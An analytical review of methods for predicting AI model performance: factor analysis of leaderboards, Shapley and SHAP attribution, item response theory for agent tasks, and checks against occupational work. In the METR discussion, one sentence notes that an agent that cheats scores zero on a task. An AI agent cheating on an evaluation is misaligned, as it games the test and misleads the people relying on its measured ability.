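This would explain most of the puzzle, though Zhu doesn't test it by repeating the prediction with the other kind of factor score. The 11% figure therefore isn't evidence that a general factor predicts economic work badly. A model with one factor, the number parallel analysis selected, would have been a more natural baseline, and its scores would probably have been close to the mean.

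With ridge regression and elastic net, three factors predict all four economic benchmarks better than the mean does. With random forests and gradient boosting, which use decision trees, the factors predict all four worse than the mean, and the squared error rises by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Both increases are much larger than the gain of 0.037.

Zhu reasonably gives more weight to the linear methods because they predict better with either set of inputs. The form of the factor scores may again partly explain why the trees do not benefit from several factors. If general ability is spread over three inputs, a regression can recover it by adding them up. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time and needs many splits to approximate a sum, which is difficult with about 77 training examples. If so, the trees fail to use information that is present in the factors. Running the trees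 on the mean and the factors together would help to test this explanation. So far, the advantage of several factors is established only for linear methods.

Zhu formed the five groups without regard to release order, and so often predicts a model's score from models released after it. The test shows how well the method fills gaps in a table from July 2026, but gives no direct evidence about models released after that. The data include release dates, so Zhu could have trained on the older models and predicted the newer ones.

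The R² values are high partly because models generally improve over time. Release timing and model scale alone explain 46% of the variance in economic scores. Predictions from the mean have 58% less squared error than predictions from timing and scale, and predictions from the three factors have 65% less. For someone choosing between models of similar age and size, these percentages are better guides than the R² values of 77% and 81%, but they are still rough.

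The leaderboard has also changed quickly. By version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis had kept only one of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, a revised AA-Omniscience, along with successors to Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and Terminal-Bench. It still runs GDPval separately, but it has replaced τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench Hard, so a new model would lack some of the scores that Zhu's equations use. A forecaster would have to fit new equations, which requires new economic scores.

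### A protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu turns the two tests into a protocol for benchmark developers who want to show that a new benchmark measures something distinct. The protocol requires only release dates and a table of scores that includes the new benchmark.

1. Adjust every benchmark for release date, fit a model with correlated factors, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
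2. Remove the new benchmark, predict it from several factors of the others, and check whether this beats the mean, with an interval that excludes zero. Use a linear method and report decision trees beside it.

According to Zhu, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a new construct, meaning a distinct ability. One that passes only the second shares structure with the other benchmarks, but a single index doesn't capture that structure. One that passes neither measures the general progress of models again.

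The first test and the adjustment for date are useful because they discourage benchmark builders from treating a shared upward trend as evidence of a common ability. The second test is a poor measure of distinctiveness. On Zhu's leaderboard, eleven of the twelve benchmarks had lower errors with three factors than with the mean, so most benchmarks might pass regardless of what they measure. Passing also shows that the other benchmarks contain more information about the new one than their average does, which, if anything, makes the new one easier to replace.

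The protocol can also misclassify benchmarks that fail both tests. If a benchmark measured a skill unrelated to anything else on the leaderboard, no combination of the other scores would predict it, and it couldn't form a shared factor on its own. The protocol would classify it as a repeat of the general trend, even though it would be the most distinctive benchmark in the table. Purely random scores would be classified the same way. Zhu recognises part of this problem, noting that the second test needs related benchmarks and that a test of a wholly new ability must be compared with something outside the leaderboard.

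Zhu also argues that the predictive gain justifies reporting the economic benchmarks separately. The 19% of the variance that three factors fail to predict is a better reason to do so, provided that it isn't mostly noise. Repeated runs could help to show how much of it is noise. If 95% of the variance in a benchmark's scores were reproducible from one run to the next and the other benchmarks predicted 81% of the variance, about 14% would be reproducible but not predicted by the other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis already runs each τ³-Banking task five times and each Terminal-Bench task three times, so it could publish such an estimate for both.

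## Which factors get the credit for a prediction

When several factors together predict a score, researchers usually try to determine which matter most. They use regression weights on the factors, weights converted back to the original benchmarks, or Shapley values, which average a predictor's contribution over every possible order of adding the predictors. If the factors are correlated, these methods can assign credit for the same prediction very differently.

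### Three ways to divide the credit

A regression weight is the change in the predicted score when one factor rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. It is hard to interpret when factors are correlated, because few AI models are strong on one factor and average on the rest.

An analyst can convert these factor weights into benchmark weights because each factor score is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Suppose the prediction is 2G + L, where G = 0.7 × exams + 0.7 × coding is general ability and L = 0.7 × coding − 0.7 × exams is a leaning towards coding. Multiplying out, the prediction equals 0.7 × exams + 2.1 × coding. In an ordinary regression, these benchmark weights stay the same however the analyst rotates the factors.

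Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In regression, the players are the predictors and the winnings are usually R², the share of variance explained. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces this use to a 1980 proposal by Lindeman and colleagues. Suppose factor A alone explains 0.75 of the variance in a score, factor B alone explains 0.70, and both together explain 0.80.

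| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B first, then A | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.425 | 0.375 |

The shares add up to 0.80, as they should. B gets nearly half of the credit even though it adds only 0.05 once A is known, because either factor could explain the same 0.65 of the variance, and averaging over the two orders gives half of that to each.

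With p predictors, the Shapley value of predictor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ R²(S and i) − R²(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other predictors, and |S| is the number of predictors in the set. An exact calculation requires 2ᵖ regressions, or 8 for three factors and 4,096 for twelve benchmarks.

A factor's Shapley share of R² does not show whether the factor raises or lowers the prediction. The figures in the example fit two factors that correlate at 0.82, with standardised regression weights of 0.55 on A and 0.39 on B. The same figures fit equally well with a correlation of 0.99 and weights of 2.9 and −2.1. In the second case, a higher B lowers the prediction for a given A, yet B's Shapley share is still 0.375.

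SHAP, the usual software method, divides the credit for a single prediction the same way. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction and measure how the expected prediction changes as each input becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average one. To rank the inputs overall, analysts commonly average the absolute values of each input's contributions across predictions.

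Calculating the expected prediction is difficult when inputs are correlated, so a common shortcut treats them as independent. In the regression with weights of 0.55 and 0.39, an AI model that is two standard deviations above average on A and average on B has a predicted score 1.10 standard deviations above average. The shortcut gives A all of the credit and B none. Without it, A gets 1.41 and B gets −0.32, because a model this strong on A would normally be strong on B too.

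### Programming in the older agent tests

Ruan and colleagues converted their weights on the factors into weights on seven benchmarks to interpret their predictions for AgentBench and AgentBoard. These weights multiply benchmark scores between 0 and 1, and the weighted scores add up to the logit of the predicted agent score.

| Benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
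| HumanEval (programming) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | −0.42 | 2.28 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.32 | −0.55 |

Programming has the largest weight on both tests, followed by general knowledge on AgentBench and mathematical reasoning on AgentBoard. The weights on the components themselves are harder to compare because Ruan and colleagues extracted the components separately for each test. The third component has a weight of −2.82 for AgentBench and 1.17 for AgentBoard, but it may not mean the same thing in both.

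The raw weights understate how much more programming contributes than general knowledge to the AgentBench prediction, because programming scores vary more. Among the 27 AI models that Ruan and colleagues list for this part of the study, the standard deviation is about 25 percentage points for HumanEval, which tests programming, and about 16 for MMLU, which tests general knowledge. A difference of one standard deviation therefore shifts the predicted logit by 0.67 for HumanEval and 0.37 for MMLU.

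The importance of programming is the more believable result because it appears on both tests. The weights for knowledge and mathematics nearly swap places between the two tests, though both are meant to measure general agentic ability, and Ruan and colleagues list the weights without intervals. With so few models and such similar predictors, the swap could easily be noise. The negative weight on GSM8K means that among models with the same scores on everything else, the regression predicts a slightly lower AgentBench score for the one that is better at word problems, not that mathematical skill makes a model a worse agent.

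Another of the paper's fits shows how misleading carried-back weights can be. For subtracting three-digit numbers, the largest weight (34.3) goes to XWinograd, a multilingual common-sense test. HumanEval, a programming test, has 20.4, and MMLU only 2.2. XWinograd scores vary less than HumanEval scores, and after adjusting for this, the two tests count about equally. The predictions were accurate, but the weights are not a reason to train a model on multilingual common-sense questions to improve its subtraction. This fit left out GSM8K, the only mathematics test, so the regression relied on other tests whose scores followed the same pattern across models.

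The same caution applies to their statement that programming is "driving agent performance", because their analysis shows only that programming scores help predict agent scores.

### The agentic factor in GDPval

Zhu used SHAP to interpret predictions of GDPval from three factors and a few facts about each configuration. The agentic factor contributes most, followed by whether the configuration reasons before answering, and then the hard-reasoning factor. Model size and whether the weights are open contribute little.

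Zhu's agentic factor differs from programming in Ruan and colleagues' analysis. SciCode, the scientific programming test, loads mainly on Zhu's academic factor and only weakly on the agentic one. The two results still agree loosely, because in both the most credit goes to the predictor most similar to the target. Zhu had several agentic tests among the predictors, while Ruan and colleagues had none, and writing working code was probably their closest substitute.

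The hard-reasoning factor consists mostly of the physics test CritPt, so it may rank third mostly because it separates the few models that do well on that test from the rest. It also overlaps heavily with the academic factor, so its lead over that factor could be largely accidental.

Reasoning before answering raises scores on many benchmarks, so the factors already include much of its effect. Its place in the SHAP ranking therefore reflects only the additional effect, up or down, that knowing whether a model reasons had on the predictions.

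Of the eight configurations with the largest errors in a ridge regression on the factors alone, six did worse on GDPval than predicted, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick. The two that did better, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6 27B, were both in non-reasoning settings. The error for Grok 4.3 was more than three times the typical error of about 0.35 standard deviations.

One explanation is that switching off reasoning lowers a model's scores more on exam questions than on office work, in which case predictions based on the factors would be too low for non-reasoning settings. A correction for this would give reasoning a negative weight after accounting for the factors. Two cases are too few to establish this explanation. Zhu interprets the errors more broadly, as a sign that GDPval rewards agentic behaviour that the other benchmarks measure only indirectly.

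### Whether size matters only through the factors

Larger models tend to have more general ability. Ilić and Gignac excluded two very large models and, across the 577 others whose parameter counts they had, found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor (0.62 using ranks). For their narrower factor of knowledge and reading, the correlation was 0.11 (0.42 using ranks). General ability rose most steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters, leveled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose gradually from 30 to 80 billion. The narrower factor stopped rising with size at around 15 to 20 billion.

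Zhu combines this result with the low SHAP ranking of size and concludes that the effect of scale reaches GDPval "through the factors alone". This is a claim about mediation, meaning that size affects GDPval only by changing the factors. If this is right, and size correlates at 0.54 with a factor that correlates at 0.9 with GDPval, then size and GDPval should correlate at 0.54 × 0.9, or about 0.49. A clearly higher correlation would indicate that size also affects GDPval by another route.

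The SHAP result is weak evidence for the claim. Developers have not published parameter counts for most of the models on Zhu's leaderboard, and a variable with mostly missing values can't contribute much to a prediction, even if its real effect is large. Ilić and Gignac studied open models released by early 2024, most of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their correlation may not hold for the commercial models of 2026. They also didn't examine other influences on ability, such as the amount of training data.

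Zhu's predictors would make mediation hard to test even with complete data on size, because the factors that predict GDPval come partly from the other three economic benchmarks. If larger models had a special advantage at agentic work, it would probably raise their Terminal-Bench scores too, and size would add nothing to a prediction that already used those scores. The result would be the same whether size improved one general ability or several separate ones.

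Ruan and colleagues' equations assume mediation, meaning that training computation affects performance on harder tasks only through capabilities. They found that capabilities predict this performance better than training computation or model size does, but this doesn't test mediation because they compared the predictors separately. They would have had to add model size or training computation to a prediction based on capabilities and check whether the errors fell. They couldn't have done this for all of the agent scores, because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 keep both figures secret.

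### Why the credit is partly arbitrary

Statisticians disagree about whether to use Shapley values for correlated predictors. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, considers averaging over orders a reasonable way to divide explained variance. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) also defends the method, using simple cases where the right answer is fairly clear.

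*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that Shapley values can take most of the credit away from the one predictor that matters. Suppose a score depends on only one predictor, with weight β, but the analyst includes d perfectly correlated predictors, counting that one. Its Shapley value falls from β² to β²/d. No method could identify the cause from such data, but an equal division can be mistaken for a finding about which predictors matter.

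Benchmarks that nearly duplicate each other cause a milder version of this problem. If an analyst adds an exact copy of factor A to the worked example, the predictions don't change, but A, its copy and B get 0.267 each. The explained variance credited to the ability behind A rises from 0.425 to 0.533 only because that ability appears twice. Dividing credit among individual benchmarks on a leaderboard with two versions of Terminal-Bench should cause the same distortion.

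*Decorrelated Variable Importance* favors measuring how much worse the prediction gets when the analyst leaves a predictor out. In the worked example, the losses are 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. These add up to much less than 0.80, but they are the right numbers for deciding which test to drop. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) goes further and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

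Rotation can change the shares even more than duplication does. Suppose factors A and B correlate at 0.82, and the analyst replaces them with their sum and their difference. The two new factors contain the same information and still explain 0.80 of the variance, but the sum now accounts for 0.798 and the difference for 0.002. An analyst using A and B would conclude that two abilities matter about equally, while one using the sum and difference would conclude that a single general ability accounts for nearly all the explained variance. The ranking of Zhu's factors also depends on the choice of rotation.

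Another weakness of Zhu's ranking is that it comes from gradient boosting, which was used because exact SHAP values are available for it. Gradient boosting is one of the tree methods with which the factors predict worse than the plain mean. With the three factors as its only inputs, it leaves roughly 46% of the variance in economic scores unexplained, compared with 19% for ridge regression.

The trees may have used the reasoning setting partly to make up for general ability that they failed to recover from the factor scores. If so, its second place reflects the trees' limitations more than its importance for GDPval. For a linear model whose inputs are treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee calculate each input's contribution as its weight times its difference from its average. Zhu could have used this formula to rank the inputs of a ridge regression. That ranking would have been more relevant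 and would have included the sign of each contribution.

The last problem is that tests similar to GDPval, such as Terminal-Bench, partly define the agentic factor used to predict it. Better statistics wouldn't solve this. The agentic factor's top ranking therefore means roughly that models which do well on other agentic tests also do well on GDPval. This is useful for filling in a missing score, but it doesn't explain what makes a model good at agentic work.

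### What an intervention would have to show

To find out whether an ability causes success at agentic work, researchers would have to change that ability and measure the effect. They could train one copy of each of several base models on programming and another on the same amount of unrelated material. Suppose a model scores 30% on AgentBench, and programming training raises its HumanEval score by ten percentage points without changing its other benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues' weights predict that its AgentBench score should rise to about 36%. If it stays at 30%, programming ability was only a marker of models that were good agents for other reasons.

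Testing a factor is harder than testing a single benchmark because researchers infer the factor from several tests. Training a model on command-line tasks might raise only its Terminal-Bench score. To show that the agentic factor matters for GDPval, the training would have to improve scores on agentic tests it didn't cover, and then raise the GDPval score by about as much as the factor predicts. The training would also have to exclude tasks that resemble those in GDPval, since otherwise the gain could come from direct practice.

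To test the effect of size, developers could train models with different parameter counts on the same data. They could then check whether models with the same factor scores but different sizes do equally well on GDPval. The factors would have to come from tests other than the economic ones, so that they didn't already include the effect being tested.

The effect of reasoning is the easiest to study, because some developers offer the same model with reasoning on and off. Comparing the two settings holds training and size fixed, unlike comparing different models. Zhu planned a check using variants with different amounts of reasoning effort but did not run it. For models with GDPval scores in both settings, the leaderboard would already show how much reasoning changes the score, and whether that is more or less than the change in the factors predicts.

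## Predicting success on individual tasks

An agent's score on a whole benchmark is much easier to predict than its success on any one task. Suppose an agent solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks, and a forecaster gives it a 70% chance on every task. The forecast is right on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to give the agent. In practice, even among METR tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always solves some and always fails others.

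Task-level data record which agents solved which tasks. Researchers can use these data to estimate how hard each task is, relate difficulty to the task's properties, and then predict success on tasks that no agent has tried.

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC only measures ranking, halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged, even though the average prediction would be far too low.

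A predictor can also reach a high AUC using only each agent's overall success rate, with no information about the tasks. If agent A solves 80 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 20, predicting an 80% chance of success for all of A's attempts and 20% for all of B's gives an AUC of 0.80 across both agents, but 0.5 for either agent alone.

### Predicting how hard a coding task is

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict difficulty from the task itself. They first fit the Rasch model from item response theory, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. They then fit a ridge regression that predicts the difficulties from a list of task features f:

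β̂ = w · f + b

The vector w contains the weights, and b is a constant. For a new task, the predicted chance of success is σ(θ − β̂), where θ is the agent's ability, estimated from tasks it has already attempted.

Most of the features are ratings by AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the issue text (a description of the problem), the tests and the reference solution, then rates qualities such as how much specialised knowledge the task needs and how complex the solution is. GPT-5.4 explores the code repository and rates qualities such as its size. Ge and colleagues also use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the issue text and the solution.

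The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GSO, a benchmark in which agents must make programs run faster. In each round, they hid a fifth of a benchmark's tasks and predicted which agents would solve them.

| Benchmark | AUC from each agent's average | AUC with ratings and embedding | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
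| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The ceiling comes from a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones. The task features close 54% of the gap between the agents' averages and the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30% on Terminal-Bench. These figures may be slightly too high, because Ge and colleagues picked 15 of 28 possible ratings by hand after seeing which ones worked on the same tasks, though with different random splits.

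Issue text alone is often less informative than the full material. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the issue text gave an AUC of 0.786, and adding the repository, tests and solution raised it to 0.845. On GSO the AUC rose from 0.710 to 0.774, mostly because of the solution. On Terminal-Bench it rose only from 0.789 to 0.799, although Ge and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial on every benchmark. Benchmark designers have solutions and tests, but a manager with a new job for an agent usually has only a description of the work, so the lower figures are more relevant to the manager.

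Predictions for a whole new benchmark were less accurate. After fitting the method to the other three benchmarks, Ge and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO using the ratings alone. Predicting from each language model's average on the other benchmarks gave 0.571 and 0.637. With an AUC of about 0.7, the method would rank a random failure above a random success about three times in ten. Ge and colleagues reasonably call these predictions a coarse first estimate.

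### Separating the model from its harness

Ge and colleagues also give the language model and the harness separate abilities and add the two:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − β)

In the fitted model, Claude Opus 4.5 has an ability of 2.61, and the harnesses Terminus 2 and Claude Code have abilities of −0.49 and −0.71. On a task with a difficulty of 2, the predicted chance of success is 53% with Terminus 2 and 47% with Claude Code. Different leaderboards rarely include the same agents, but they often share models or harnesses, so estimating models and harnesses separately makes it possible to put the leaderboards' results on one scale.

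It also allows predictions for pairings that nobody has run, provided that the model and the harness each appear elsewhere in the data.

| Benchmark | AUC from each task's solve rate | AUC for unseen pairings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

An agent's result on a task is much easier to predict when other agents have already attempted that task, because their results show how hard it is. On SWE-bench Verified, predicting from the tasks' solve rates alone gives an AUC of 0.852, while predicting from the agents' averages gave 0.718 in the earlier test. The held-out results differed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that knowing the task helps more than knowing the agent.

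The evidence that model ability and harness ability combine by addition is less convincing. On held-out results from SWE-bench Verified, the sum gave an AUC of 0.939, but using only the larger or only the smaller of the two abilities gave 0.937. A version in which some models benefit more than others from a good harness matched the sum. The estimates for individual harnesses are also unreliable, since 46 of the 72 appear only once and a strong model can make its harness look good. Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised harnesses.

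Predicting an agent's ability can still save some testing. For 30 unseen pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the prediction made before the agent had attempted any tasks was off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 69%. Matching that accuracy by testing the agent took about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the prediction no longer gave an advantage.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) estimates how much the performance of AI agents doing scientific work depends on their base model. It compares eight statistical models that use two abilities for each base model, knowledge and reasoning, estimated with item response theory. The best-fitting statistical model also includes the agent's environment and the scope of the problem, and it attributes 45.2% of the explained variance to the base model. Across all eight, the base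 model's share ranges from 31% to 46%, and the environments and tasks account for the rest.

Higher reasoning ability predicted better performance in all 16 combinations of environment and scope, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.48 to 5.76, so the size of an agent's advantage in one environment is a poor guide to its size in another. The 45.2% is a share of only the explained variance, and it would probably be smaller among base models of more similar ability.

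### Rating tasks on scales set in advance

Estimating a task's difficulty with the Rasch model requires results from many agents. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead define scales of difficulty before looking at results. *Nature* published their study on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

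The ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) method rates tasks on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A separate score measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

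GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its agreement with the consensus of five human raters averaged 0.86. The ratings also showed that benchmark names can be misleading about what the questions require. For instance, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was also rated as considerably demanding on most of the other scales. This is another reason to be careful about naming a factor after the benchmarks that load on it.

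To measure an AI model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the success rate against the demand level and fit a logistic curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the AI model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of hard science questions would lower its average score but should barely change the 4.3, because the questions at each level would be about as hard as before.

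Doing this for every scale gives a profile of 18 abilities. Among the 15 AI models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, and apparently at understanding other people's beliefs, though only about 300 questions tested that.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate how an AI model's ability profile could explain a failure. In their non-compensatory view of ability, a model with an ability of 2 on a scale will probably fail a question that demands 4, whatever its other strengths.

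The main prediction test uses a separate random forest for each AI model, trained on that model's own results, with the question's 18 demand ratings and its guessability as inputs. Because the test doesn't compare ability profiles with demands, it is better evidence for the ratings than for the profiles. The other two predictors, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a random forest based on averaged word embeddings, use the text of the question. The table gives average AUCs, with more weight on the more accurate AI models.

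| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Zhou and colleagues calculate the AUC separately for each AI model, so predicting a model's average score for every question would give an AUC of 0.5. Their figures therefore aren't comparable with those in *Agent Psychometrics*, where some of the accuracy comes from telling strong agents from weak ones.

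The demand ratings are no better for ranking on familiar tasks, but they do better on unfamiliar ones. They also give more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama model. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, training takes about 4 seconds on a laptop for each AI model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama model.

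The advantage nearly disappears for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15. On new benchmarks, the AUC for o1 was 0.710 with the demand ratings and 0.704 with the fine-tuned Llama model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too few of the questions are hard enough for such models, and that the questions cover too few of the possible combinations of demands. The shortage of hard questions would be worse for the strongest models of late 2026. The questions are also all text, and few resemble agentic work, so the test provides little evidence about agents that use tools for hours.

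### Do factors depend too much on the sample?

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI models, because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide range of tests. If all or none of the AI models in a sample have a capability, it explains no differences between them, so no factor will represent it. A new generation of models can therefore produce different factors. The team also considers it inconsistent to believe that AI models have only one to three underlying capabilities while describing their abilities as jagged, or very uneven.

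The objection about sampling is sound, but how much it matters depends on the prediction. Suppose every agent in the data can use a command line. No command-line factor will appear, but predictions for similar agents won't be less accurate, because those agents don't differ in that skill. Predictions fail when a new agent lacks the skill, or when a new task requires more of it than any earlier task did.

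AI abilities can be uneven even if a few factors underlie them, because factor models leave part of each benchmark's variance unexplained and the unevenness can lie in that part. The team cites the disagreement between studies that found one factor and studies that found several as evidence that the factor structure is unstable. But those studies also used different tests and different rules for counting factors, so the changing population of AI models can't explain all of the disagreement.

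Scales set in advance also depend on samples. In the *Nature* version of their study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that how they select questions for each ability curve makes the curves depend on which demands tend to occur together. The levels are also defined relative to a human population. A question is at level 4, for instance, if it would take a sample of about 10,000 people to be over 95% sure that at least one of them could answer it.

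The choice of scales is also partly arbitrary. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice matters little if researchers then check which scales predict performance. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted almost as well as all 18. The scales are somewhat like rotated factors, because several sets can predict about equally well without any being the true list of abilities.

Evaluating each AI model separately also requires a lot of data. ADeLe had over 16,000 results per AI model, whereas SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and each one is expensive to run. With so few results, it helps to learn about the tasks from other agents' results, as Ge and colleagues do.

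Their method combines the two approaches. It estimates abilities and difficulties from many agents' results, then predicts the difficulty of new tasks from their rated features. Zhou and colleagues point to an older example from psychometrics, the linear logistic test model, which calculates an item's difficulty from its demands and so can be applied to new items. Factors alone can't predict success on a task that nobody has attempted, because there is no measure of how much the task depends on each factor. Rated demands could supply that information. The 2025 prediction test had no factor-based predictor, so it doesn't show whether adding factor scores to the demand ratings would improve the predictions.

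### Tasks that are unexpectedly hard

Rated features have been much less successful at explaining why some tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tries to do this for METR's software tasks. The "capabilities spike" in the title refers to agents being much better at some kinds of task than at others.

The study's author calculated how far success rates differed from the predictions of METR's time-horizon curve, averaged over GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 yes-or-no features, including whether it resembles typical training data, whether an agent can check its progress with little effort, and whether known approaches are enough to solve it.

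The author named the three most promising features in advance. All three had small effects with wide intervals, and one was in the wrong direction. In a wider set of features, the only significant result in the expected direction was for tasks that known approaches can solve, and it was barely significant on one of three measures.

This is compatible with the more encouraging results of Ge and colleagues, who predicted a task's whole difficulty. The METR analysis first removed the part that human working time explains, which is probably the easiest part to predict. Its ratings were also cruder, with two levels instead of up to five, and GPT-5.4 didn't see reference solutions.

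The remaining variation is also noisy. With METR's usual six runs per task, one AI model's success rate can have a standard error of 20 percentage points from chance alone, and the average of four models can have one of about 10. Errors in the human times add more noise, and an agent that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly.

The author still believes that the spike is real and suspects that it depends mainly on how closely a task resembles the training data and whether an agent can solve it by gradual improvement. METR's tasks may be too similar to one another to show this, since nearly all are software tasks that a program can score. More detailed ratings made with access to the solutions would be a fairer test, but the author has seen the full results and would now need new tasks to run it without bias.

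## Checks against occupational tasks and real work

Success at predicting one benchmark from others may not carry over to paid work, because benchmarks share features that jobs lack. A benchmark task usually comes with a complete brief, the necessary files and a fixed grading method. Even GDPval, whose tasks come from professionals, mostly works this way. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client. The model gets the client's request and a price list and has to look up WHO standards online, but the request doesn't change during the task.

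Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which can raise scores without improving the work customers get. Benchmark subjects also don't reflect the mix of jobs in the economy. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into topics like mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

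A little arithmetic shows how much can go wrong. In Zhu's held-out test, three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94. Suppose GDPval in turn correlates at 0.7 with how well models do paid work. If a is the first correlation and b the second, the correlation between the factors and paid work must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

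Here that means anywhere from 0.41 to 0.90. Only a direct comparison with paid work can narrow the range.

Comparing the factors with real work requires a measure of work that somebody wanted, judged by the standards of the people who would use or pay for it. The measure must be independent of the tests that produced the factors, and results must be available for many models. No study yet meets all these requirements.

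### Synthetic tests for single occupations

Wan and colleagues built cheap tests for individual occupations and compared them with GDPval. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. For each task, GPT-5-mini played a worker, and an interviewer asked for a prompt that had saved the worker 90% to 100% of the time the task would otherwise take. GPT-5.2 then checked that someone in that occupation would do this work and that the prompt could be answered as written. If the prompt failed, the interviewer asked for one that had saved less time.

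This produced 50 prompts for each of 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and cost less than $1,000 in total. Wan and colleagues estimate, with low to medium confidence, that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000.

The synthetic test covered ten models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. A language model compared each answer with one from o3-mini. The rank correlation between the synthetic scores and GDPval scores for the same occupation averaged 0.67, so the two tests ordered about three in four pairs of models the same way.

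Wan and colleagues don't state how many of the ten models they included in the GDPval comparison. Even with all ten, a correlation of 0.67 for one occupation would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than one might expect, because the same few models are used for every occupation.

General benchmarks also predict GDPval scores. The synthetic tests matched or beat them in most cases, and Wan and colleagues report statistical significance for seven out of nine. In their introduction, they make the slightly stronger claim that the synthetic tests are more predictive than generic benchmarks. But a single general benchmark is a weak baseline. An average of several is usually more reliable, and in Zhu's test the average was hard to beat.

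It is also unclear how much the tests capture about particular occupations. In a separate check on 20 work activities, Wan and colleagues ranked models using synthetic prompts and prompts from real chatbot users, and the two rankings correlated at 0.67. Rankings from synthetic tests of two different sets of activities correlated at 0.86, so the source of the prompts affected the rankings more than the kind of work did. Noise in the real prompts may explain some of this difference, but the result suggests that the tests mostly measure a general ability to answer synthetic prompts.

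A more direct check would be whether the synthetic test for accountants predicts GDPval scores for accountants better than it predicts scores for nurses. Wan and colleagues don't report this check, so the 0.67 is still compatible with a single general factor that orders the models similarly in every occupation.

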